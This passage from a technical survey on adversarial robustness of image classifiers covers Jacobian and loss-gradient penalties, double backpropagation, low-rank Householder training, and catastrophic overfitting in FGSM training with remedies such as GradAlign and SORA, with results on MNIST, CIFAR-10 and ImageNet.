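The input direction that changes the logits most may not change the predicted class, so penalising the operator norm protects against changes that don't help an attacker as well as those that do. In the worked example, with p = ∞ and q = 1, the steps (1, 1) and (−1, −1) change the logits most, by a total of 5, but neither changes the predicted class when ε = 0.5. The FGSM step (−1, 1) changes the logits by a total of only 3 but reaches the decision boundary.

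### Jacobian penalties as a bound on the adversarial loss

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, connect the penalty to cross-entropy by replacing the loss factor with its largest possible value. No entry of p − y exceeds 1 in absolute value, so for an L∞ attack

ε‖Jᵀr‖₁ ≤ ε‖J‖₁,₁

where ‖J‖₁,₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of J. For L2 attacks they use the length of p − y, which is at most √2, and obtain a penalty on ‖J‖_F² plus a constant.

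Wu and Li present this as a bound on the first-order estimate. But the entries of p − y stay below 1 at every input, so within a linear region the bound also holds for the actual rise in the loss. It therefore covers confident predictions, where the worst-case loss can be large even though the input gradient is tiny. Covering these cases makes the bound loose. In the worked example with ε = 0.1, the bound on the rise is 0.5, whereas the actual rise is 0.065. The penalty may be too strong, so Wu and Li multiply it by an adjustable factor λ, but with λ below 1 the penalised loss is no longer guaranteed to be a bound.

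They then ask whether a low penalised loss on the training images carries over to new ones. To answer this, they use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. The complexity bound for the ordinary loss grows with the Jacobian norm and with √(P/n), where P is the number of weights and n the number of training examples. Smaller Jacobians should therefore improve generalisation on both clean and attacked images.

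The bound is too large to be informative about the paper's own experiment, which used more than 100,000 weights and 1,000 MNIST images. Even with the strongest penalty, the bound is in the thousands, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. The proof also treats the limit on the Jacobian norm as fixed in advance, although that limit depends on the training data.

The experiment supports the direction of the claim. Under 20-step PGD with an L2 bound of 0.5, accuracy rose from 69.2% without a penalty to 86.7% with a weak one, as ‖J‖_F² fell from 1,280 to 10.3. Clean accuracy rose from 89.5% to 93.3%. A penalty ten times stronger reduced ‖J‖_F² to 3.1 but raised accuracy under attack only to 87.6%. Under L∞ attacks with a bound of 0.03, a tenth of the usual one for MNIST, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 88.7%. Wu and Li did not compare the penalty with adversarial training.

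### Low-rank Householder training

All these penalties require derivatives with respect to the input. Tiana C. Johnson and Donsub Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, instead obtain sensitive directions from the values that a ReLU network computes in its forward pass. Let z now be the vector of values entering a layer's ReLUs, and let v be the unit vector along its negative part. Then

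ReLU(z) = z − v(vᵀz)

For z = (3, −4, −3), the vector v is (0, −0.8, −0.6) and vᵀz is 5, so the formula gives (3, 0, 0). Together, the ReLUs in a layer therefore subtract only the component of z along a single direction, v. Substituting this formula at every layer splits the network into an affine map without ReLUs and a correction whose rank is at most the number of ReLU layers. This is the low-rank Householder expansion, named after Householder reflections.

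The expansion reproduces the network's output at x exactly, but in general it does not reproduce the Jacobian. If z changes by (0, 0.3, −0.4), the real ReLUs still output (3, 0, 0), but the formula with v held fixed passes the whole change on to the next layer.

For each ReLU layer, the method computes how much the ReLUs changed their inputs during training and passes this difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed, which gives a vector of logit changes. It then multiplies each vector by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the results to the network's logits, and penalises the cross-entropy between the altered logits and the original prediction.

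An experiment on MNIST links the expansion to real attacks. For the network tested, the expansion gives seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space. AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on 28.01% of images, with perturbations of up to a tenth of each image's L2 norm. Removing the seven directions from the perturbations cut this rate to 9.20%, whereas removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

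A training epoch took 12.7 seconds, equivalent to adversarial training with about 2.8 PGD steps. Training with 40 steps took 110.5 seconds per epoch. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with L2 bounds as fractions of the image's norm:

| Bound | No defence | Householder training | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
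| L2, 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| L2, 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| L2, 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| L∞, 0.100 | 25.00% | 70.05% | 86.47% | 88.67% |
| L∞, 0.150 | 0.00% | 12.57% | 38.42% | 47.76% |

At small bounds, the method matches PGD training, but the undefended network does almost as well, so there is little robustness to gain. At an L2 bound of 0.012, the best result is only ten images out of 10,000 better than the undefended network. At larger bounds, which are more informative, the method does improve on no defence, but PGD training does better still. Adversarial examples transferred from other networks were less effective than direct attacks, so this test gave no sign of gradient masking.

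Johnson and Rim attribute the weaker results at large bounds to the expansion being local, since a large perturbation can cross many switching points. The penalty also does not use the true label, so it may suppress logit changes that would not change the decision.

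## Penalties on the norm of the loss gradient

Penalising the input gradient of the loss, instead of the Jacobian, makes the penalty depend on the label, because the loss factor selects the combination of logits that matters for the true class. But the loss factor can also shrink on its own, which lowers the penalty without making the network more robust.

### From the adversarial loss to the penalty

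To first order, an attacker raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient, so adversarial training minimises

L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖_q

One can train on this sum directly, using clean images only.

Many papers penalise the square of the norm. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) derives the square by replacing the hard limit on the perturbation's size s with a term, s²/(2c), subtracted from the increase in loss that the attacker maximises. To first order, the attacker then maximises s‖∇ₓL‖ − s²/(2c), which is largest at s = c‖∇ₓL‖, where it equals (c/2)‖∇ₓL‖². This attacker makes only small changes to images with a small gradient, whereas a hard limit allows the same maximum change to every image.

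For the L2 norm, splitting the gradient into its two factors gives

‖∇ₓL‖₂² = rᵀJJᵀr

Each entry of JJᵀ is the inner product of two logits' input gradients. The squared Frobenius norm of J is the trace of JJᵀ, so it weights every logit equally. The random-projection estimator of Hoffman and colleagues computes vᵀJJᵀv for a random unit vector v, and the loss-gradient penalty replaces v with r. The penalty therefore needs no averaging over random directions, but it constrains J in only one logit direction per image, with a strength proportional to the squared length of r.

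For two classes, the norm of the loss gradient is exactly (1 − p_y) times the gradient gap. An image with p_y = 0.99 therefore gets 1/50 of the weight of one with p_y = 0.5, or 1/2,500 if the penalty uses the squared norm. A Jacobian penalty gives both images the same weight.

### Lowering the penalty without gaining robustness

The worked example shows how differently the two penalties respond to changes that do not alter any decision. In each row below, an L∞ attacker needs ε = 0.5 to reach the decision boundary.

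| Change to the classifier | ‖J‖_F² | ‖∇ₓL‖₂² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.207 |
| Add (10, 10) to every row of the weights | 627 | 0.207 |
| Divide the logits by 10 | 0.07 | 0.022 |
| Multiply the logits by 10 | 700 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The loss gradient has the advantage of being unaffected by shared gradients. The last row shows its weakness, because the penalty almost disappears there even though the Jacobian grows.

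As the logits grow from zero, the L1 norm of the loss gradient rises to a peak of 0.60 at 0.8 times the original logits, then falls to 0.29 at twice the original logits and 0.10 at three times. Beyond the peak, larger logits lower both the clean loss and the penalty, so neither term limits their growth. The loss-gradient penalty can therefore encourage the same overconfidence that masks gradients. With the Frobenius penalty, by contrast, the best weights were about 1.7 times the original ones.

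Misclassified training images counteract this. On these images, enlarging the logits makes the network more confident in the wrong class, so r approaches its maximum length while J keeps growing, and both the loss and the penalty rise. The penalty probably works best when the network cannot fit all its training images, or when label smoothing raises the loss on extremely confident predictions.

Finlay and Oberman give conditions under which a small gradient does guarantee robustness. They use the margin loss, for which no perturbation of size ε can change the decision if

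(logit gap − ω(ε)) / ‖gradient of the margin loss‖ ≥ ε

Here the norm is the dual norm, and ω(ε) is the largest error of the linear approximation within distance ε of any image. This is the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap, corrected for curvature.

The penalty can also use a different loss factor. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a variant that replaces the label with a uniform distribution over the K classes. The loss factor becomes p − 1/K, which is zero for a uniform prediction and has a length of about 0.95 for a confident one among ten classes. Overconfidence would raise this penalty, but the penalty no longer depends on which class is correct. *DeepDefense* (2025) instead constrains the gradient's direction, so that perturbations at right angles to the image leave the loss unchanged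 to first order. The length of r does not affect whether a gradient meets this condition.

### Double backpropagation and finite differences

Drucker and Le Cun introduced the penalty in the early 1990s to help networks generalise, and called the method double backpropagation. The paper that proposed defensive distillation mentioned it as a possible defence against adversarial examples, and Ross and Doshi-Velez then studied it for that purpose. Each training step backpropagates the loss to the input to get the gradient g = ∇ₓL, then adds the norm of g, times a coefficient, to the loss. It then differentiates this total with respect to the weights by backpropagating through both the forward pass and the first backward pass.

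For a single weight w, the last step uses the derivative

∂g/∂w = (∂J/∂w)ᵀ r + Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) ∂z/∂w

The part of the penalty's gradient that contains ∂J/∂w changes the Jacobian J, and the rest changes the loss factor by moving the logits. Gradient descent follows the sum and gives no extra weight to the part that changes the Jacobian.

Keeping both passes in memory and differentiating through them is expensive. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks and replaced it with finite differences. They compute g, scale it to a unit vector d, and then treat d as a constant. The penalty becomes

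((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²

with h = 0.01, and ordinary backpropagation is enough to differentiate it. For L∞ attacks, d has the signs of the gradient's entries. On networks for CIFAR-10, this was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. The difference also measures a rise in the loss over a real distance, so it registers curvature and ReLU switching points that the gradient at x misses.

On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 images with four methods, one of them gradient-free, and kept the most successful attack on each image. At an L∞ bound of 8/255, the network trained with their strongest penalty had 41.3% accuracy, compared with 54.0% for seven-step adversarial training at the same bound and 1.1% without a defence. The penalised network was more accurate than the adversarially trained one on clean images (91.0% against 83.7%) and trained in 5.2 hours instead of 12.1. Finlay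 and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about five points, which fits the network they trained adversarially at 2/255, but the one trained at 8/255 was almost 13 points ahead.

Their ImageNet model took 34 hours to train on four GPUs, compared with 20 hours for an undefended one. Under an L∞ attack of size 2/255, the correct class stayed among the top five for 47.2% of images, up from 9.8%. At 8/255, it did so for 4.1%. They had trained this model with an L2 penalty, which does not match an L∞ attack, and had no adversarially trained model for comparison.

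The need to reduce computation still motivates newer methods. *DREG* (2026) avoids differentiating through the whole network by penalising each layer separately. Its penalty combines the norms of the rows of a layer's weight matrix with the slope of the activation function at each unit's current input. Like other Jacobian penalties, it contains no loss factor.

### A Swin Transformer trained on clean images

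The strongest evidence for the loss-gradient penalty comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained Swin-B, the base-size Swin Transformer, on ImageNet. This image network uses smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. Starting from a standard pre-trained model, they trained for 100 passes through the data with double backpropagation and the loss

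0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 is the standard deviation used to normalise the pixels, so ε/σ is the attacker's bound in normalised pixel units. Relative to the clean loss, the gradient term has 1.5 times the weight that the first-order expansion gives it. The table compares the result with adversarial training with three PGD steps, starting from the same kind of pre-trained model. The middle columns show accuracy under AutoAttack.

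| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, PGD-3 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the compute. This is close to the ratio of their forward and backward passes, which is five with the penalty to eight with PGD-3. Ordinary training takes two. Training for another 30 epochs with the weights changed to 0.6 and 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested larger bounds with 100-step PGD. Adversarial training's lead grew but stayed below ten points up to 32/255.

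Several checks tested whether the penalised model only appeared robust because its gradients were misleading. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based parts raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. The penalised model kept 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained model, but only 54% under 100-step PGD applied to it directly. If its gradients had been misleading, the transferred examples should have worked better than the direct attack. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the bound on the perturbation grew.

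On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and a bound of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with PGD-3 training. Clean accuracy was 77.74% with the penalty and 69.81% with PGD-3 training. The PGD-3 baseline was fairly weak. The larger network of Madry and colleagues had 87.25% clean accuracy and about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack's targeted DLR attack.

### Gradient norms of standard and robust networks

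Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured the L1 norm of the loss gradient for publicly available models on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The norm averaged 3892 for a standard Swin-B and 37 for an adversarially trained one.

Most of this hundredfold difference must come from the Jacobian, because the loss factor cannot explain a difference of this size. The robust model misclassified 23% of the images. On a misclassified image, the true class has probability at most one half, so the absolute values of the entries of r add up to at least 1. Averaged over all images, this sum was therefore at least 0.23. For the standard model, the average was at most 2, which is less than nine times as much.

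By contrast, a standard ResNet-50 in the same comparison had small gradients on some images without being robust on them. PGD-10 failed on 0.25% of the images (about 25), where the gradient norm averaged 0.03, compared with 3021 on the images where the attack succeeded. But AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 0.00%. The gradients on those 25 images were probably small because the predictions were saturated, which makes the loss factor tiny.

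### Why the activation function matters

Earlier attempts at this penalty had produced much weaker results on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the difference to ReLU. They took a pre-trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape, and fine-tuned it for three passes through the data because the swap had destroyed its accuracy. They fine-tuned the ReLU version in the same way and then trained each network for 50 passes:

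| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | PGD-3, clean | PGD-3, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty but only one point with adversarial training.

The derivative of a single unit a · φ(wx + b) with respect to its input x is a · w · φ′(wx + b). If φ is a ReLU, φ′ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Lowering b far enough would switch the unit off and remove its contribution to the input gradient. But the penalty's derivative with respect to b is zero until the unit switches off, when the penalty jumps, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow toward that change. With a smooth φ, this derivative contains φ″, which is about 0.8 at zero for GELU, so training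 can adjust b gradually. Adversarial training needs only first derivatives, so it works with either kind of unit.

The missing φ″ also removes the sum over ∇²z_k from the input Hessian of a ReLU network, whose Jacobian changes only in jumps. A small gradient at the image is therefore weak evidence about the gradient beyond the nearest switching point. A ReLU network could fail because training might not reduce the penalty properly, or because the gradient might be small only near the image. The second failure would not lower clean accuracy, which fell to 17%, so the training failure seems more important here. The training failure also depends on the strength of the penalty, since Finlay and Oberman had trained ReLU networks successfully with finite differences, though they achieved less robustness.

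Smoother activations may help even without a penalty. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) recommends them over an explicit gradient penalty for stabilising attributions (estimates of how much each pixel influenced a prediction), because they lower the input curvature with much less computation.

The loss-gradient penalty also lowered curvature in Swin-B. The largest curvature in the input Hessian averaged 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million for the ordinary model, where a few extreme images dominate the average. The two robust models were almost indistinguishable at the clean images, but the gradient norm and the curvature rose faster in the penalised model along the path of a five-step PGD attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this model overfits to the clean images. The penalty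 acts only at those images, while adversarial training also adjusts the network at perturbed inputs, and this difference probably accounts for much of the 4.5-point gap under AutoAttack.

Random noise did little to close it. Adding Gaussian noise during ten further passes through the data raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%.

### Training stability and the sharpness of the loss

Besides smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a warm-up learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Without either, accuracy collapsed at the penalty strengths required to compete with adversarial training. They point to the drastic changes in the gradient norm at the start of training. For a standard Swin-B with a gradient norm of 3892, the penalty term is above 70, while the clean loss of an accurate classifier is around 1. Adam divides each weight's update by a running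 estimate of the size of its recent gradients, which keeps such a large term from causing equally large steps.

Later in training, the small gradient may itself cause trouble. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, study the sharpness of the adversarial loss, meaning its largest second derivative with respect to the weights. Let M = ∂g/∂w be the matrix of mixed derivatives, which records how the input gradient changes with all the weights. Differentiating ε‖g‖₂ twice in a weight direction v gives a term

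ε‖Mv‖₂² / ‖g‖₂

plus a negative correction and a third-derivative term, which they treat as negligible. The division by ‖g‖₂ means that the loss becomes sharper as the input gradient shrinks, unless M shrinks too. Geometrically, a norm has the shape of a cone, and its curvature grows without limit toward the tip. The squared norm has no such tip, but its derivative grows with the norm, which makes the start of training harder.

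The correction matters more than Xu and Zhang acknowledge. They argue that near a good fit, M is mainly the product of two vectors, the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input and its gradient with respect to the weights. For a network with a single output, that part of M changes only the length of g, and the correction cancels its contribution exactly, leaving only changes in the direction of g. The term fades if g is small because the network is confident, since M then shrinks in proportion to g, but it can grow if g is small because the Jacobian is small. By this reasoning, the penalty sharpens the loss most when it is actually making the network robust.

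The measurements in the same paper do not depend on this derivation. Xu and Zhang trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 with PGD and cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after 100 passes through the data. Over the next 50 passes, the sharpness of the adversarial loss roughly quadrupled. In ordinary training, the sharpness of the clean loss dropped almost to zero after a further cut to 0.001. Saturation would explain the drop. Once the network is confident about every training image, which rarely happens in adversarial training, both p − y and diag(p) − ppᵀ are close to zero, and so is the curvature.

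In a simple model of gradient descent with momentum 0.9, training is stable only if the sharpness is below 3.8 divided by the learning rate. This limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01. A sharper loss therefore requires a lower learning rate, which is consistent with the low warm-up rate, although the experiments used adversarial training rather than the gradient penalty.

Other evidence on sharpness is mixed. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) proves the claim in its title, but logistic regression is a simpler model than a neural network. Feng and Paudice trained neural networks adversarially with large steps and saw sharpness rise at first, then oscillate with a downward trend. The stability limit may reconcile these results, since large steps keep the network out of sharp regions and each cut in the learning rate lets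 it return to them.

### Misclassified images

The two kinds of robust Swin-B, adversarially trained and penalised, differ most on clean images they misclassify. In the adversarially trained model, the gradient norms form two groups, and misclassified images fall mostly in the group with large norms. The penalised model (weights 0.6 and 1.4) has no such split, and many of its misclassified images have small gradient norms.

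The loss factor probably explains much of the split in the adversarially trained model. The absolute entries of r add up to at least 1 for a misclassified image but only 0.1 for a correct prediction with p_y = 0.95. With equal gradient gaps, the misclassified image would have a gradient about ten times as long or more. The gradient norm of the public adversarially trained Swin-B averaged 76 on images where PGD-10 succeeded and 11 where it failed. The loss factor alone could produce this sevenfold difference, since the images where PGD-10 succeeded include those the model already misclassified.

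This is an interpretation, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report only the norm of the product, not its two factors. It also doesn't explain the penalised model's small gradients. That model makes about as many mistakes, and r has the same lower limit on each of them. Its small gradients on these images must therefore come from a smaller Jacobian, or from wrong classes whose gradients partly cancel when r combines them. One would expect a smaller Jacobian from a penalty that puts the most weight on images with a large r. Measuring the gradient of the margin loss on the same images would help separate the two explanations, since its loss factor has a fixed length and involves only one wrong class.

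## The sudden collapse of single-step adversarial training

FGSM training takes the least computation of any form of adversarial training. Each training step takes two forward and two backward passes, four in total, compared with 22 for PGD-10. But after becoming more robust for many epochs, the network often loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks within a single epoch, while still resisting FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in 2020.

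Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ bound of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM had been almost as strong an attack as PGD before it suddenly became nearly useless. Training uses only FGSM examples, so the drop in PGD accuracy did not show up in the training loss or accuracy.

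### One sign step and gradient alignment

A single FGSM step produces the largest possible loss if the gradient is constant within the bound. PGD depends less on this local linearity because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure local linearity by gradient alignment, which is the average over images of

cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

where each entry of η is random and uniform between −ε and ε. The alignment is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 if the gradients at nearby points are almost at right angles. In the ResNet-18 run, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch of the collapse.

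The cosine between two gradients doesn't depend on their lengths, so changes in the size of the loss factor barely affect it. In the worked example, an FGSM step of 0.1 makes the gradient about a quarter longer, but the cosine between the old and new gradients is above 0.999. With logits ten times larger, the same step makes the gradient about 20 times longer and still barely changes its direction.

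### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point within the bound, taking a sign step of 1.25ε and clipping the result back to the bound. They suggested this works by making the perturbations more varied, because plain FGSM reaches only the corners of the bound, where every pixel has changed by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by moving PGD's training perturbations to the corners. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so multi-step training does not need this variety.

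They argue instead that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. For a sign step of size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel after clipping is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With α = 1.25ε this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 for a bound of 8/255. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The full step of 8/255 gave 36.35%. (All three results use early stopping, which selects a network from before any collapse.)

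A shorter step stays closer to the image, where the linear estimate is more accurate, but training still fails at larger bounds. The random start raised the largest bound at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 the accuracy was again 0%.

### A filter that amplifies noise

Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed the collapse even in a small network with one convolutional layer of four filters, followed by ReLUs and a linear output layer. During the collapse, one filter became a version of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and its weights grew. Setting this filter to zero after the collapse raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

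A network with a single filter and a single output shows why. Each image patch contributes to the input gradient only if its ReLU is on, so the cosine depends on which patches are on at x and at x + η. Suppose that 2 out of 100 patches are on at x, that noise turns on 48 more, and that every patch has the same output weight. The cosine is then 2/√(2 · 50) = 0.2. The loss factor cancels, so the misalignment comes entirely from the Jacobian. Similarly, the trained Laplace filter's output was negative for most patches of a clean image, and a little noise made it positive for nearly half of them.

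FGSM is a good attack early in training because the alignment starts high. For a one-layer network with random weights and many filters and patches, Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that the alignment is at least 0.5, and an untrained ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse in deep networks to particular filters.

### GradAlign and other penalties on nonlinearity

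The GradAlign penalty keeps the gradients aligned by adding

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)))

to the FGSM training loss. On CIFAR-10, it prevented the collapse even with a bound of 32/255 and in training runs of up to 200 epochs, and the resulting robustness was close to that of PGD-10 training. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at large bounds, and adding GradAlign prevented that too. At bounds up to 6/255, all the methods performed about equally well.

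The penalty needs double backpropagation, which made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training. Judging by the number of passes, PGD training with about five steps would take the same time. The strength λ also has to grow with the bound, from 0.03 at 1/255 to 2 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose these values using the test set, which may have helped their method slightly.

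GradAlign supplements adversarial training, whereas earlier penalties on nonlinearity were meant to replace it. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of these, the CURE penalty, which compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance away in the FGSM direction. The paper uses this direction because the gradient tends to point where the loss curves most. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of largest curvature was 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples.

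Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks with CURE for 20 epochs. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger network kept 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered the larger network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and the gradient-free SPSA attack left it at 44.5%. These checks showed no sign of gradient masking, so reducing curvature seems to produce real robustness, though less than adversarial training.

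The local linearity regulariser (LLR) from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) searches within the bound for the perturbation δ at which the linear estimate of the loss is most wrong. It then penalises both that error and the size of the first-order term δᵀ∇ₓL. The largest error and the largest first-order term together limit how much any perturbation can raise the loss. The paper reports that the search needs far fewer steps than adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider LLR to need about as much computation as PGD training, and their two-step PGD model was more robust than a model trained using LLR with the same number of steps.

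ELLE, proposed by Abad Rocamora and colleagues in 2024, avoids double backpropagation. It picks a random point on the line between two perturbed images and penalises the difference between the loss there and the value interpolated from the losses at the two ends. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also penalises the error of the linear estimate and combines this penalty with a scaled step size.

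| Penalty | What it makes small | Can a smaller loss factor lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | The angle between the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point | No, if only the length of the loss factor changes |
| CURE | The length of the difference between two gradients | Yes |
| LLR | The largest error of the linear estimate, and the first-order term | Yes |
| ELLE | The error of linear interpolation between two losses | Yes |

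As with the loss-gradient penalty, an overconfident network could therefore reduce every penalty in the table except GradAlign without becoming more robust. Combining the penalty with adversarial training limits this, because confident mistakes on perturbed images produce a high loss.

*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found, in experiments with a simple network, that high local linearity might be sufficient to avoid the collapse but is not necessary.

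### Gradients concentrated in a few pixels

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, attribute the collapse to an interaction between the L∞ bound and gradients that are concentrated in a few input entries. They measure the concentration of a gradient g by the participation ratio

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

If n entries of g are equally large and the rest are zero, PR₁ equals n. The cosine between the FGSM step and the gradient is √(PR₁/d), where d is the number of input entries.

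CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 entries. If a tenth of them account for almost the whole gradient, the cosine between the gradient and the FGSM step is about 0.32. FGSM still moves each of the other entries by ε, however small its gradient is. These moves add almost nothing to the predicted rise in the loss, but they take the image much further from the point where FGSM computed the gradient.

One remedy is to replace the L∞ bound with an L_p bound, for which the best step under the linear estimate is

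ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

applied entry by entry. For p = 2 this step points along the gradient, and as p grows it approaches the FGSM step. In between, entries with small gradients move less. In the experiments by Mehouachi and Jabari, values of p of 32 or more delayed the collapse without preventing it, whereas lower values prevented it but gave less robustness to L∞ attacks. Their adaptive method therefore lowers p when the gradient becomes more concentrated. They report competitive robustness without added noise or a penalty.

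They started from the observation that L∞ training with a bound of 8/255 collapsed while L2 training with a bound of 32/255 did not. This is weak evidence about the choice of norm because the L2 steps were also much shorter, which alone could explain why L2 training was stable. An FGSM step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of up to 1.74, about 14 times the L2 bound.

### Training examples whose attack lowers the loss

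Once the loss is no longer close to linear, an FGSM step can lower it. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls the resulting images abnormal adversarial examples. Training on them lowers the loss further at points where it is already low, but not at nearby points where it is high. This further distorts the decision boundary and produces more abnormal examples. Lin reports that their appearance is closely related to the start of the collapse, and that suppressing them can prevent the collapse.

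Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, varied the size of the FGSM step on a collapsed network that had been trained with steps of 8/255. The network's accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was high again at 6/255, so the loss rises and then falls along the FGSM direction. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes. It explains how accuracy under FGSM can exceed accuracy on clean images.

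The order of events suggests that abnormal examples make the collapse worse but do not start it. Teymourian and colleagues tracked an FGSM training run in which gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, and the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly diverged about 50 batches later. The share of abnormal examples began to rise only after alignment had begun to fall. However, this is only one run, and a few abnormal examples could matter before their share visibly rises.

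### Choosing the step size with SORA

SORA uses curvature to set the size of the training perturbations without computing a Hessian. FGSM training already computes one input gradient, g, to build the perturbation. It also backpropagates from the perturbed image to update the weights, and extending this pass to the input gives a second gradient, g′, at almost no extra cost. The cosine between g and g′, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, gives an early warning of collapse. To set the step size, SORA uses the related quantity

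v = sign(g)ᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁

which is 1 if the gradient has not changed and negative if the loss is falling at the end of the step. The largest allowed step for the next batch is

α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

or 2ε if v is at least 1, where v is now a moving average over batches. With ε = 8/255, the step shrinks only if v falls below about 0.68. SORA draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and α* and adds it to a random start.

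Unlike PertAlign, v depends on the length of the loss factor. In the worked example, the loss factor grows along an FGSM step of 0.1, so v is about 1.26. In a deep network, such growth could hide some of the Jacobian's turning.

The clearest results are on datasets where other fast methods struggled. The table shows results at 8/255 for PathMNIST (a set of medical images) and ImageNet-100. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the FGSM step, and AAER penalises abnormal adversarial examples.

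| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

Teymourian and colleagues ran SORA with the same settings on every dataset. For the other methods, they used the best single configuration from earlier papers. They report that further tuning either failed on PathMNIST or produced settings that performed much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

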